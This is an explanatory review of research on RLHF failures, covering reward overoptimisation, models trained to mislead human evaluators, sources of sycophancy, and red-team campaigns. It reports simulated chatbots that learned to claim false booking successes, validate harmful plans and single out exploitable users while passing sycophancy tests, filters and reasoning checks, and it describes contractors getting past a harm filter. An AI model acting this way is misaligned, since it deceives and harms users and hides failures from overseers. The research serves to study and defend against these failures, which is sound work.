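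For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues changed how OpenAI worked with its raters. They collected comparisons in large batches, trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly gave them feedback. Raters then agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73 percent). Raters preferred the new models' summaries to human-written ones, and the team checked that the models were not simply copying. The team had also moved to larger models and altered the training algorithm, so it is unclear how much the closer work with raters contributed to this apparent success.

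Two years before ChatGPT, Stiennon and colleagues also measured overoptimisation with human raters. They trained models against the same reward model, varying the drift penalty to change how strongly each was optimised, and had raters compare each model's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse even though the reward model predicted that they were getting better. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

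The same project measured length bias. Raters made small edits to improve summaries, and the team checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When an edit made the summary shorter, the larger reward model scored it higher 62.6 percent of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4 percent of the time. The reward model was therefore more biased towards length than people were, so the raters' taste can't account for all of the bias. The trained models did write longer summaries. After the team corrected for length, its best model's win rate against human-written summaries fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65 percent, so most of the improvement didn't come from length.

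### Replacing the raters with an artificial judge

Every point on a curve like Stiennon's requires many human comparisons, which are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which appeared in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human raters. The researchers used this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and scored its answers with the gold model.

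They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n selection, leaves the language model unchanged: it produces n answers to each prompt, and the answer with the highest score from the small reward model wins. Let d be the square root of the drift (the KL divergence from the starting model), and let R be the gold model's score, set to zero for the starting model. The results fitted two curves:

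Best-of-n selection: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between methods and depend on the small reward model. In both curves, a describes the gain from optimisation, and b describes how quickly errors in the small reward model reduce that gain.

In a made-up case of best-of-n selection with a = 1 and b = 0.25, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, where the drift is 4. The drift from best-of-n selection is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is close to log n − 1 for large n. Reaching a drift of 4 therefore takes about e⁵, or 148, samples per prompt.

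| Samples per prompt (n) | Drift | d | True quality (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The small reward model's score would rise all the way down this table, so a developer who watched only that score would choose 60,000 samples and lose a third of the possible improvement. Ten samples would have achieved most of that improvement. A better reward model, with b at half its value, would double the height of the peak and move it to d = 4.

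Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples before testing it with up to 60,000, so its success there was a real prediction. They also offer an explanation for its coefficients, a and b. Part of any reward model's score is noise, so the highest-scoring answers are partly lucky, and quality rises more slowly than the score. They think a reflects this effect. But under their assumptions, noise alone would never make quality fall. They attribute the fall, and most of b, to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. A reward model may, for example, keep rewarding longer answers after extra length has stopped helping. In similar experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

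This setup let researchers test remedies cheaply. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The drift penalty raised the small reward model's score at a given amount of drift but not the gold score, so it helped about as much as stopping the training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also calculated that collecting fresh feedback during training should raise the peak, but did not test this.

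Using a gold model as the judge leaves out human error. Its scores are correct by definition, so an answer that would fool a person counts as good if it scores highly. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study. They also point out that reward models may resemble one another, in which case a small one would match a gold model better than it could match people. The exact coefficients are therefore of little use for predicting how a chatbot will behave. The rise and fall is more general, since Stiennon and colleagues had already seen it with human raters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 in methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a reward model.

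### Whether training makes errors harder to catch

To study errors that people approve, researchers need human judges and questions with known answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such sets of questions. QuALITY contains questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. APPS contains programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, which a correct program must pass. Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 did the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder did the programming.

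The team used three rewards. For QuALITY, they trained one reward model on people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. For APPS, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers watched people check programs, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. They therefore rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, almost as high as the correlation of those judgements with each other (0.63).

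To judge the results, the team hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork for the reading task, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or college students. For the programming task, they recruited 10 computer science or electronic engineering students. The readers had three minutes and access to the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

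| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF made people approve more answers, but the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase does not come from the trained model failing on different questions. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, and the error rate rose for at least 71 percent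 of evaluators in each of the three settings.

The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. On QuALITY, the original model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, which included made-up statistics, was more convincing. On APPS, the trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which wrong programs often passed.

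Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Such probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but the probe did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. A detector that works on planted misbehaviour may therefore fail on misbehaviour that arises unintentionally during training.

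In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report serious problems they found when they tried to build on the published code. Without those problems, these results would have been the clearest laboratory evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The code cut each QuALITY passage to its first 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that in 86 to 88 percent of examples too little remained to determine the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the passage. Training could therefore reward how convincing an argument sounded but hardly ever whether it was correct. When the researchers reran the original training, the resulting models chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

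They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can process passages of this length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. In their rerun of the original, by contrast, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model failed to become more accurate, but the original result also depended on the choice of model or on the lack of reasoning.

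Wen's team replied that these limits were part of the design, because a real rater with little time cannot check a long passage either. They added that popular training software often truncates text, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to accept this. Some developers probably train this way. But their paper described the setup as ordinary RLHF and did not mention the missing text. A developer who wanted correct answers would not knowingly hide the evidence from both the model and its judge.

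The QuALITY results are still informative about people, because evaluators with the passage in front of them accepted many more wrong answers after the model had trained on plausibility alone. But the results are weak evidence about how often normal RLHF has this effect. The APPS results may be sounder, but the experiment's code also shortened roughly a third of the programming problems, and a limit of 384 tokens on the model's answers may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat any of the human evaluations, so nobody knows how much of the APPS effect would remain if these problems were fixed.

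They do not doubt that optimising for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. The laboratory evidence for this failure is therefore less secure than it first appeared. But outsiders could find the fault because the code was public, and they could rerun the training on about eight graphics processors in three days per run. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the training code for the April 2025 version of GPT-4o or rerun its training.

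### Where sycophancy enters the training

Outsiders can also compare stages of training if a developer publishes the model after each one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after pre-training on raw text, after supervised fine-tuning on written examples of good answers, after training on preferences, and in their final form.

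The first of their three tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user objected. The second, drawn from Anthropic's 2022 sycophancy tests, measured how often it agreed with the user's stated opinions. The third measured how often it responded to personal questions and statements by validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct advice or accepting a doubtful premise. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic answers before and after preference training.

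| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agreeing with stated opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flattering the user's self-image | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, but most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 3's largest increase after fine-tuning came during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which followed preference training. Its agreement with stated opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 percent in that stage. A developer would therefore have been wrong to attribute all the sycophancy in the finished model to preferences.

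The team also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy in each model, confirmed that strengthening or weakening it changed the model's behaviour, and measured how strongly different datasets activated it. The four datasets that activated it most strongly in each model all came from supervised fine-tuning, which used far more data than preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this is suggestive and does not prove that those datasets caused the sycophancy.

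Their results do not rule out RLHF as a cause of flattery. None of the three models learned preferences through RLHF in the usual sense. Two were trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and the third with a related method. If chatbots trained with RLHF wrote some of the fine-tuning examples, the open models may also have picked up flattery that RLHF had produced in those chatbots. And a model that already agrees with 92 percent of stated opinions cannot become much more agreeable on that test.

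Other evidence suggests that human preferences contribute to sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. It also cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, amplified sycophancy. But alignment tuning usually includes supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison may combine the effects of the two stages that Yang and colleagues separated.

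Shapira and colleagues argue that the effect depends on what the learned reward favours. That would make these findings easier to reconcile, and could also explain why Yang and colleagues found both increases and decreases. The mild effect in three open recipes is therefore weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a model trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, where the reward may favour agreement much more strongly.

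The difference matters for choosing a fix. Shapira and colleagues propose changing the training to prevent a model from agreeing with users more than it did before, while otherwise keeping it as close as possible to what normal training would produce. This would address an increase like the one OpenAI suspected in GPT-4o, but it would do little for a model like SmolLM3, which already agreed with almost everything. Such a model needs different fine-tuning data, which a developer can discover by testing it between stages, before any user has talked to it.

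### How far the results carry over to products

None of these experiments measures how common the failures are in real use. In one setting, Wen's evaluators accepted 65 percent of certain wrong answers, but the questions were difficult ones that the model had failed both before and after training. Nobody knows what share of a chatbot's conversations resemble those. Sycophancy tests have the same problem. After preference training, Yang's three models scored between 74 and 88 percent on a test of flattering the user's self-image, while Anthropic's study of real requests for guidance found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations. Neither figure could have been worked out from the other, because the models were different and the test counts some answers as sycophantic, such as sympathetic or indirect ones, that a study of real conversations might not.

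Small models and hurried raters may also not represent the most advanced systems. The critique of Wen's experiment supports this doubt, since the fall in accuracy disappeared in a setup with a newer model, even with the shortened passages. Gao and colleagues likewise warn that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, which theirs were not. In their experiments, though, size mattered less than one might expect. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same drift, and the small reward model overestimated its quality by about as much. This compares only two sizes, both tiny by current standards.

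The doubt about raters is weaker. Three minutes is short for a passage of 5,000 tokens, but Wen and colleagues point out that voters on public comparison sites may spend only about a minute on a judgement. The evaluators in Saunders and colleagues' experiment had no time limit and still missed most of the critical errors, so more time does not solve the problem. Wen and colleagues did not test highly skilled evaluators, who might do much better. But if a developer trains on hurried judgements, an experiment with hurried raters is a fair imitation of its training.

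The mechanisms probably carry over to larger models better than the numbers do. In 2020, too much optimisation against a flawed reward made summaries worse. Five years later, OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's flattery also involved a reward that had drifted away from what the company wanted. The public experiments were small mostly because of their budgets. Chandna and colleagues had to wait days for eight graphics processors, whereas a large developer can train versions of its best model with and without a suspect reward signal and never release either. OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy before the April update, although Anthropic had published one in 2022.

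## Can simulated users and recruited participants stand in for customers?

A customer who asks a chatbot whether to quit smoking, or which side was right in a family quarrel, may reward the answer they hoped for. Researchers without customers have tried to reproduce this by having a language model play the customer and training a chatbot on its ratings, and by paying people to talk to chatbots about their own lives.

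### Training on simulated ratings

The most relevant simulation appeared in November 2024, five months before the GPT-4o update. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. A copy of Llama played the user in most conversations and rated the replies from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini did both in one setting where Llama was not realistic enough.

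In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the model. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Their algorithm, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, suits customer feedback because it can learn from ratings of single replies, and customers usually rate one reply rather than choose between two. Unlike standard RLHF, it has no separate reward model, but it still rewards replies that please the rater.

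The team tried four settings. In the therapy setting, users described a temptation, such as drinking, gambling or theft, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it, so the model learned to give such replies. When a pharmacist with a lottery habit wrote that she might sell the pharmacy's medication to pay for tickets, the trained model called her plan clever and told her how to avoid notice. In the political setting, the model was fairly agreeable before training and strongly endorsed even extreme views afterwards.

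In the booking setting, users asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event tickets, and the booking tool returned an error they could not see. Users tended to give low ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, ignore the error, or suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as gambling or neglecting their medication. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

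These behaviours emerged within a few rounds of training. The team saw similar changes in Gemma 2, another family of open models, including in a version with 27 billion parameters.

### When only a few users are exploitable

Every user in these experiments gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth, so they mixed these exploitable users with others who gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the rest appropriately.

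The exploitable users' profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify. But the model also learned to target them when the only difference was their favourite colour. In another test, the profiles and opening messages were identical, so the model had to identify exploitable users from the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75 percent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 percent of those with others.

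The solution to the RLHF objective that Shapira and colleagues use helps explain why a small minority is enough, although the simulation used a different algorithm. Suppose the drift penalty λ is 0.25 and the model initially gives a harmful reply 1 percent of the time. Exploitable users score that reply two points above a good one, and everyone else scores it two points below. If the model can tell the users apart, training raises the rate of harmful replies to 97 percent for exploitable users and lowers it to almost zero for the others, whether exploitable users make up 2 or 50 percent of the population. If the model cannot tell them apart, only the average score matters, and with 2 percent exploitable users the average clearly favours the good reply.

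Customers are more vulnerable to this than paid raters. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Customers reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, and a product with memory may store it.

### Tests and fixes that failed

The researchers ran two published sycophancy tests and a toxicity test on the trained models. The scores often did not change, even for models trained entirely on exploitable users. The therapy model trained with 2 percent exploitable users scored no differently from the original model. These tests measure behaviour towards a general population, and this model behaved well towards most people.

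In the therapy setting, adding safety data to the training improved scores on the standard tests, but the harmful behaviour persisted even when safety data made up as much as 75 percent of the training examples. A developer who relied on those scores would have wrongly thought the fix was working.

The team also had GPT-4o-mini filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline cases.

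Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers asked a trained therapy model to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Having another model read conversations like those used in training did work, at least for overt behaviour. Only the developer can normally do this, because outsiders don't know what those conversations look like.

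### What the simulation anticipated

OpenAI wrote that the April update to GPT-4o had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Anger and impulsive decisions were among the twelve topics in the therapy setting. The simulation had revealed the incentive that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down creates, and the direction it would push a model.

Thumbs ratings were the only reward in the simulation but one of several in GPT-4o's training. GPT-4o also became more flattering in general, while the most worrying model from the simulation singled out a minority of users. A standard sycophancy test would therefore have been more likely to catch the GPT-4o update than to catch that model.

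The simulation could not show how many real users reward such replies, or how strongly. A developer needs to know both to decide how much weight to give thumbs data. That data is still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI also said it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Williams and colleagues had chosen therapy and advice as realistic uses without seeing any such traffic, but they could not tell how common those uses were.

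The simulated users were written to be exploitable, so one could object that the simulation proves little. The team told Claude to make some of them easily convinced by the therapist, and told another model how to rate the replies. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the setup are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that turn out well. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, not to measure how often it would. Given the result with 2 percent exploitable users, only a small minority of real people would have to rate replies this way for manipulation to emerge. Real people might do so because they enjoy validation, rate a reply before its consequences appear, or cannot see what the chatbot has done. Some might also reward bad behaviour on purpose.

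This reply is most convincing for the booking setting, where users only have to be unable to see the error, as customers often are, and need not be gullible. It is less convincing for the therapy setting, where the users reward encouragement, so it is almost assumed that the model will learn to encourage them. The more surprising findings there are the targeting and the failure of the fixes.

While writing the paper, the researchers noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They thought this training might explain one case but did not test that. There were therefore some hints of the problem in consumer products before the simulation, but no controlled demonstration.

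### Whether real people reward flattery

Williams and colleagues did not train on ratings from real users because doing so would have been expensive and, in these settings, ethically difficult. Other researchers have recruited people to test parts of the problem. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied flattering advice about personal conflicts. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave a fuller account of the 28-day experiment by OpenAI and MIT on loneliness and dependence. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute led or took part in two more trials. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied companionship, and *People readily follow personal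 advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied personal advice.

| Study | Participants | Use of the chatbot | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | 800 | One conversation of eight turns | Custom model, made sycophantic or not |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | ChatGPT with GPT-4o |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, plus 1,506 who used it only once | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | Llama 3.1 70B, made warmer or colder |
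| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One 20-minute conversation, with a follow-up two to three weeks later | GPT-4o with custom instructions |

Cheng and colleagues provide the evidence most relevant to RLHF. Their participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with one of two versions of the custom model. The sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did. On seven-point scales, people who talked to it rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship than people who talked to the other version.

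Participants also rated the sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to use the model again. Each participant talked to only one version, so these ratings are more like a customer's thumbs-up than a rater's choice between two answers. The simulation had assumed that some people would reward validation, and this experiment showed it in ordinary people not selected for gullibility. But a 9 percent advantage is much weaker evidence of exploitability than the behaviour written into the simulated users. The experiment had no neutral version, because participants tended to take neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may come from people disliking criticism rather than liking flattery.

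Another 1,605 people read written answers to invented conflicts, and the effects on their judgement were larger. About half were told either that a person had written the answer or that an AI had. Those told it was an AI trusted it less but were influenced just as much, so labelling an answer as a chatbot's would probably not protect people from flattery.

The study appeared after the GPT-4o episode, but researchers could have measured the effect without such an episode. The main experiment needed only 800 people, a custom model and one conversation per person.

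### What changes over four weeks

Fang and colleagues' trial came out in March 2025, a month before the GPT-4o update. It compared text with two kinds of voice, and open-ended conversations with personal and non-personal ones. Controlling for time spent, people who used voice ended the trial slightly less lonely (by an estimated 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4) and slightly less dependent (by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5) than people who typed. These advantages shrank with heavy use. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but reduced dependence.

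Loneliness fell slightly across the trial and people socialised a little less, but because there was no group without a chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season. The trial is useful evidence about a consumer product but very little evidence about RLHF, because it did not vary how agreeable the model was or how its developers had trained it.

Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity, to make five versions of the model that ranged from cold and formal to very warm and personal. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage had fallen to 4 points, because participants tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Participants never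 found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who used the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and about 6 points more interest in seeking AI companionship in future. A month of use did not measurably improve their mental or social health. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would come to want the model more while liking it less. The number fell to 11 when they compared emotional conversations with a warm version to political conversations with a cold one.

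This exposes a weakness in RLHF that raters are unlikely to reveal. Developers usually collect preferences after a single exchange, when warmth is most appealing, so the ratings overstate how much people will like that warmth later. OpenAI gave a related explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy, saying it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The trial used an open model much smaller than the leading commercial ones, but the researchers also tested 100 released models for the same kind of warmth. On a scale where 1 was their warmest version, the median model from 2025 scored 0.28, and attachment was highest at 0.5. They needed only test prompts for this comparison, not customer conversations.

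### Whether people act on the advice

In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, 75.6 percent of people who had discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships later reported following GPT-4o's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of a control group that had discussed hobbies. Discussing a personal problem therefore raised the share who reported following advice by about 16 points. It brought no lasting improvement in well-being compared with talking about hobbies.

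Flattery might have less effect on what people do than on what they say they will do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), most of the 572 participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and the rest served as advisers. Those deciding talked to ChatGPT-5.5, to one of the advisers or to nobody, and neither kind of advice changed their decisions. But donating a prize is very different from apologising to a friend, and the experiment did not compare flattering and frank advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications. Cheng and colleagues did find a difference when participants wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. After non-sycophantic answers, 75 percent apologised or admitted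 fault, compared with 50 percent after sycophantic ones. However, this analysis was exploratory, and participants risked nothing by writing a message for researchers.

### What payment, consent and a fixed end change

Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial received $100 for completing it, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and they averaged 5.3. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Dependent customers don't need reminders to use a chatbot, but in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), researchers reminded participants to use their assigned chatbot for ten minutes a day. The researchers also checked a fifth of accounts for people who had marked the task as complete without following the instructions.

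Fang and colleagues collected a little over 300 messages per participant, whereas the 19 harmed users in Moore and colleagues' study averaged about 20,600. A trial that pays participants to talk to a chatbot for a few minutes a day cannot show what happens to people who choose to do so for hours.

Payment also can help keep participants who dislike a model in the study. Customers are free to leave, so a company's later ratings come mainly from those who stayed. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 89 percent of the daily users completed the month, including many assigned to a version they might have abandoned in ordinary life. This allowed the researchers to observe people growing to like the colder models more. A company that looked only at early engagement might have withdrawn those models within days.

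Consent restricts what researchers can test. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) said in their preprint that they chose relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress. Luettgau and colleagues told participants to treat the advice with caution and gave them information about mental health support. They also avoided intensive or crisis-related use, and used a classifier to check every reply so they could replace harmful ones before participants saw them. By their count, 22 of the 2,302 participants would otherwise have received at least one potentially harmful reply. The true number may be higher, since they reviewed only the replies the classifier flagged. The trial could therefore estimate how often GPT-4o gave harmful advice, but not how that advice would affect people who received it.

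A known end date affects people too. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. At the end of the trial, 44 percent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. Some of this attachment may be a reaction to the approaching loss, which customers seldom face unless a company withdraws a model. The month also involved only about two to three and a half hours of conversation, which is too little to show much about a habit that lasts a year.

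Researchers can't study very rare harms with trials of this size. At the rate OpenAI estimated for possible psychosis or mania, a trial with 2,028 people would include one or two such users in a given week, and researchers who noticed them would have a duty to step in.

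## What do hired red teams find, and what do they miss?

A trial with paid participants reveals only the failures that come up in ordinary conversation, so it may miss rare ones. A red team tries to provoke failures instead. Developers were hiring red teams before ChatGPT appeared, so we can compare what those teams found with what the public found later.

### How a campaign works

OpenAI has used outside red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs them. The company first decides which risks matter most, then recruits people who know about them. The areas covered included cybersecurity and the natural sciences for GPT-4, and misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3.

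The company then chooses which version of the model to test. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the findings may be out of date by release. Testing the released product gives the most realistic results, but by then the public is using it too. Testers receive instructions, which may be open-ended or tied to a particular threat. They record each prompt and answer, the type of problem, and how serious it is.

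Afterwards, staff decide whether each example breaks an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one. They turn some examples into automated tests, which are much cheaper to repeat than a campaign.

Open-ended testing can reveal problems that nobody had listed. For example, a small group testing GPT-4o's speech found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice, and OpenAI built safeguards and a test for this. There is no sign that RLHF caused the problem.

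### What Anthropic's crowdworkers found

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed public account of a red team from before ChatGPT. Anthropic hired 324 people in the United States, almost all through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, to try to make a chatbot say offensive or harmful things. The workers had a few example topics but could choose their own. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, and after about four turns they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. The workers made 38,961 attacks and considered about 35 percent of them successful.

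Without knowing which model they had, they attacked models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, and four types:

- a plain language model;
- a model prompted with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
- a prompted model that generated 16 answers and showed only the two that a reward model considered least harmful;
- a model trained with RLHF against the same reward model.

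The larger RLHF models were harder to attack, judging by the reward model's score for the worst answer in each conversation, while the other types of model showed no trend with size. But RLHF had trained the RLHF models to raise that score, so their result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type. The model that chose among 16 answers was the hardest to attack, but Ganguli and colleagues suspect that it was often harmless only because it was evasive.

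People also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. Three reviewers reread each of 1,000 conversations and rated the attacker's success on the same scale. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. The raters who supply the comparisons for RLHF disagree in the same way, so using a red team doesn't avoid this basic problem with the method.

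The collection also had gaps. About 50 workers made 80 percent of the attacks, and some reused a template to earn money faster. Nobody tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, although the models had trained partly on code. Anthropic's own staff had informally found a type of successful attack on the RLHF model that did not appear in the workers' data. Hiring more people with the same instructions and pay would not necessarily have filled these gaps.

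### Redwood's story filter and ChatGPT's first weeks

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, used hired attackers to try to eliminate one kind of failure. It reported the work in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), which had the same first author as the 2019 study of "smart copiers". The researchers built a system that read three sentences of a story and added a fourth, which was not supposed to describe anyone being injured. One model wrote candidate sentences, and a second model, the filter, rejected any it classified as describing an injury.

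Contractors wrote passages that described an injury but got past the filter, and the team retrained the filter on them. The training data eventually included about 6,400 passages written by people and about 12,500 automatic paraphrases. After retraining, the time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 20 minutes to 44, or from 13 to 26 when they used software that helped them revise their text.

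The team also tested the filters on 100,033 ordinary passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The original and final filters each missed two of the injuries, too few to show whether retraining made any difference on ordinary stories. The filters rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages. A story generator can try another sentence, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would frustrate its users.

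Four months after the paper, Ziegler published a reassessment under the name dmz, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). The project had fallen well short of its aim, and he thought the first announcement had been too positive. A colleague had found a glaring failure in about 40 minutes, a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, such as one that only implied a throat had been slit the day before.

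dmz blamed the instructions for this. They told contractors to get the filter's estimate of injury as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious, which is easiest with an injury that barely counts. He also suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the filter learning to recognise the contractors' style. If so, the doubling in attack time says little about how the filter would cope with somebody new.

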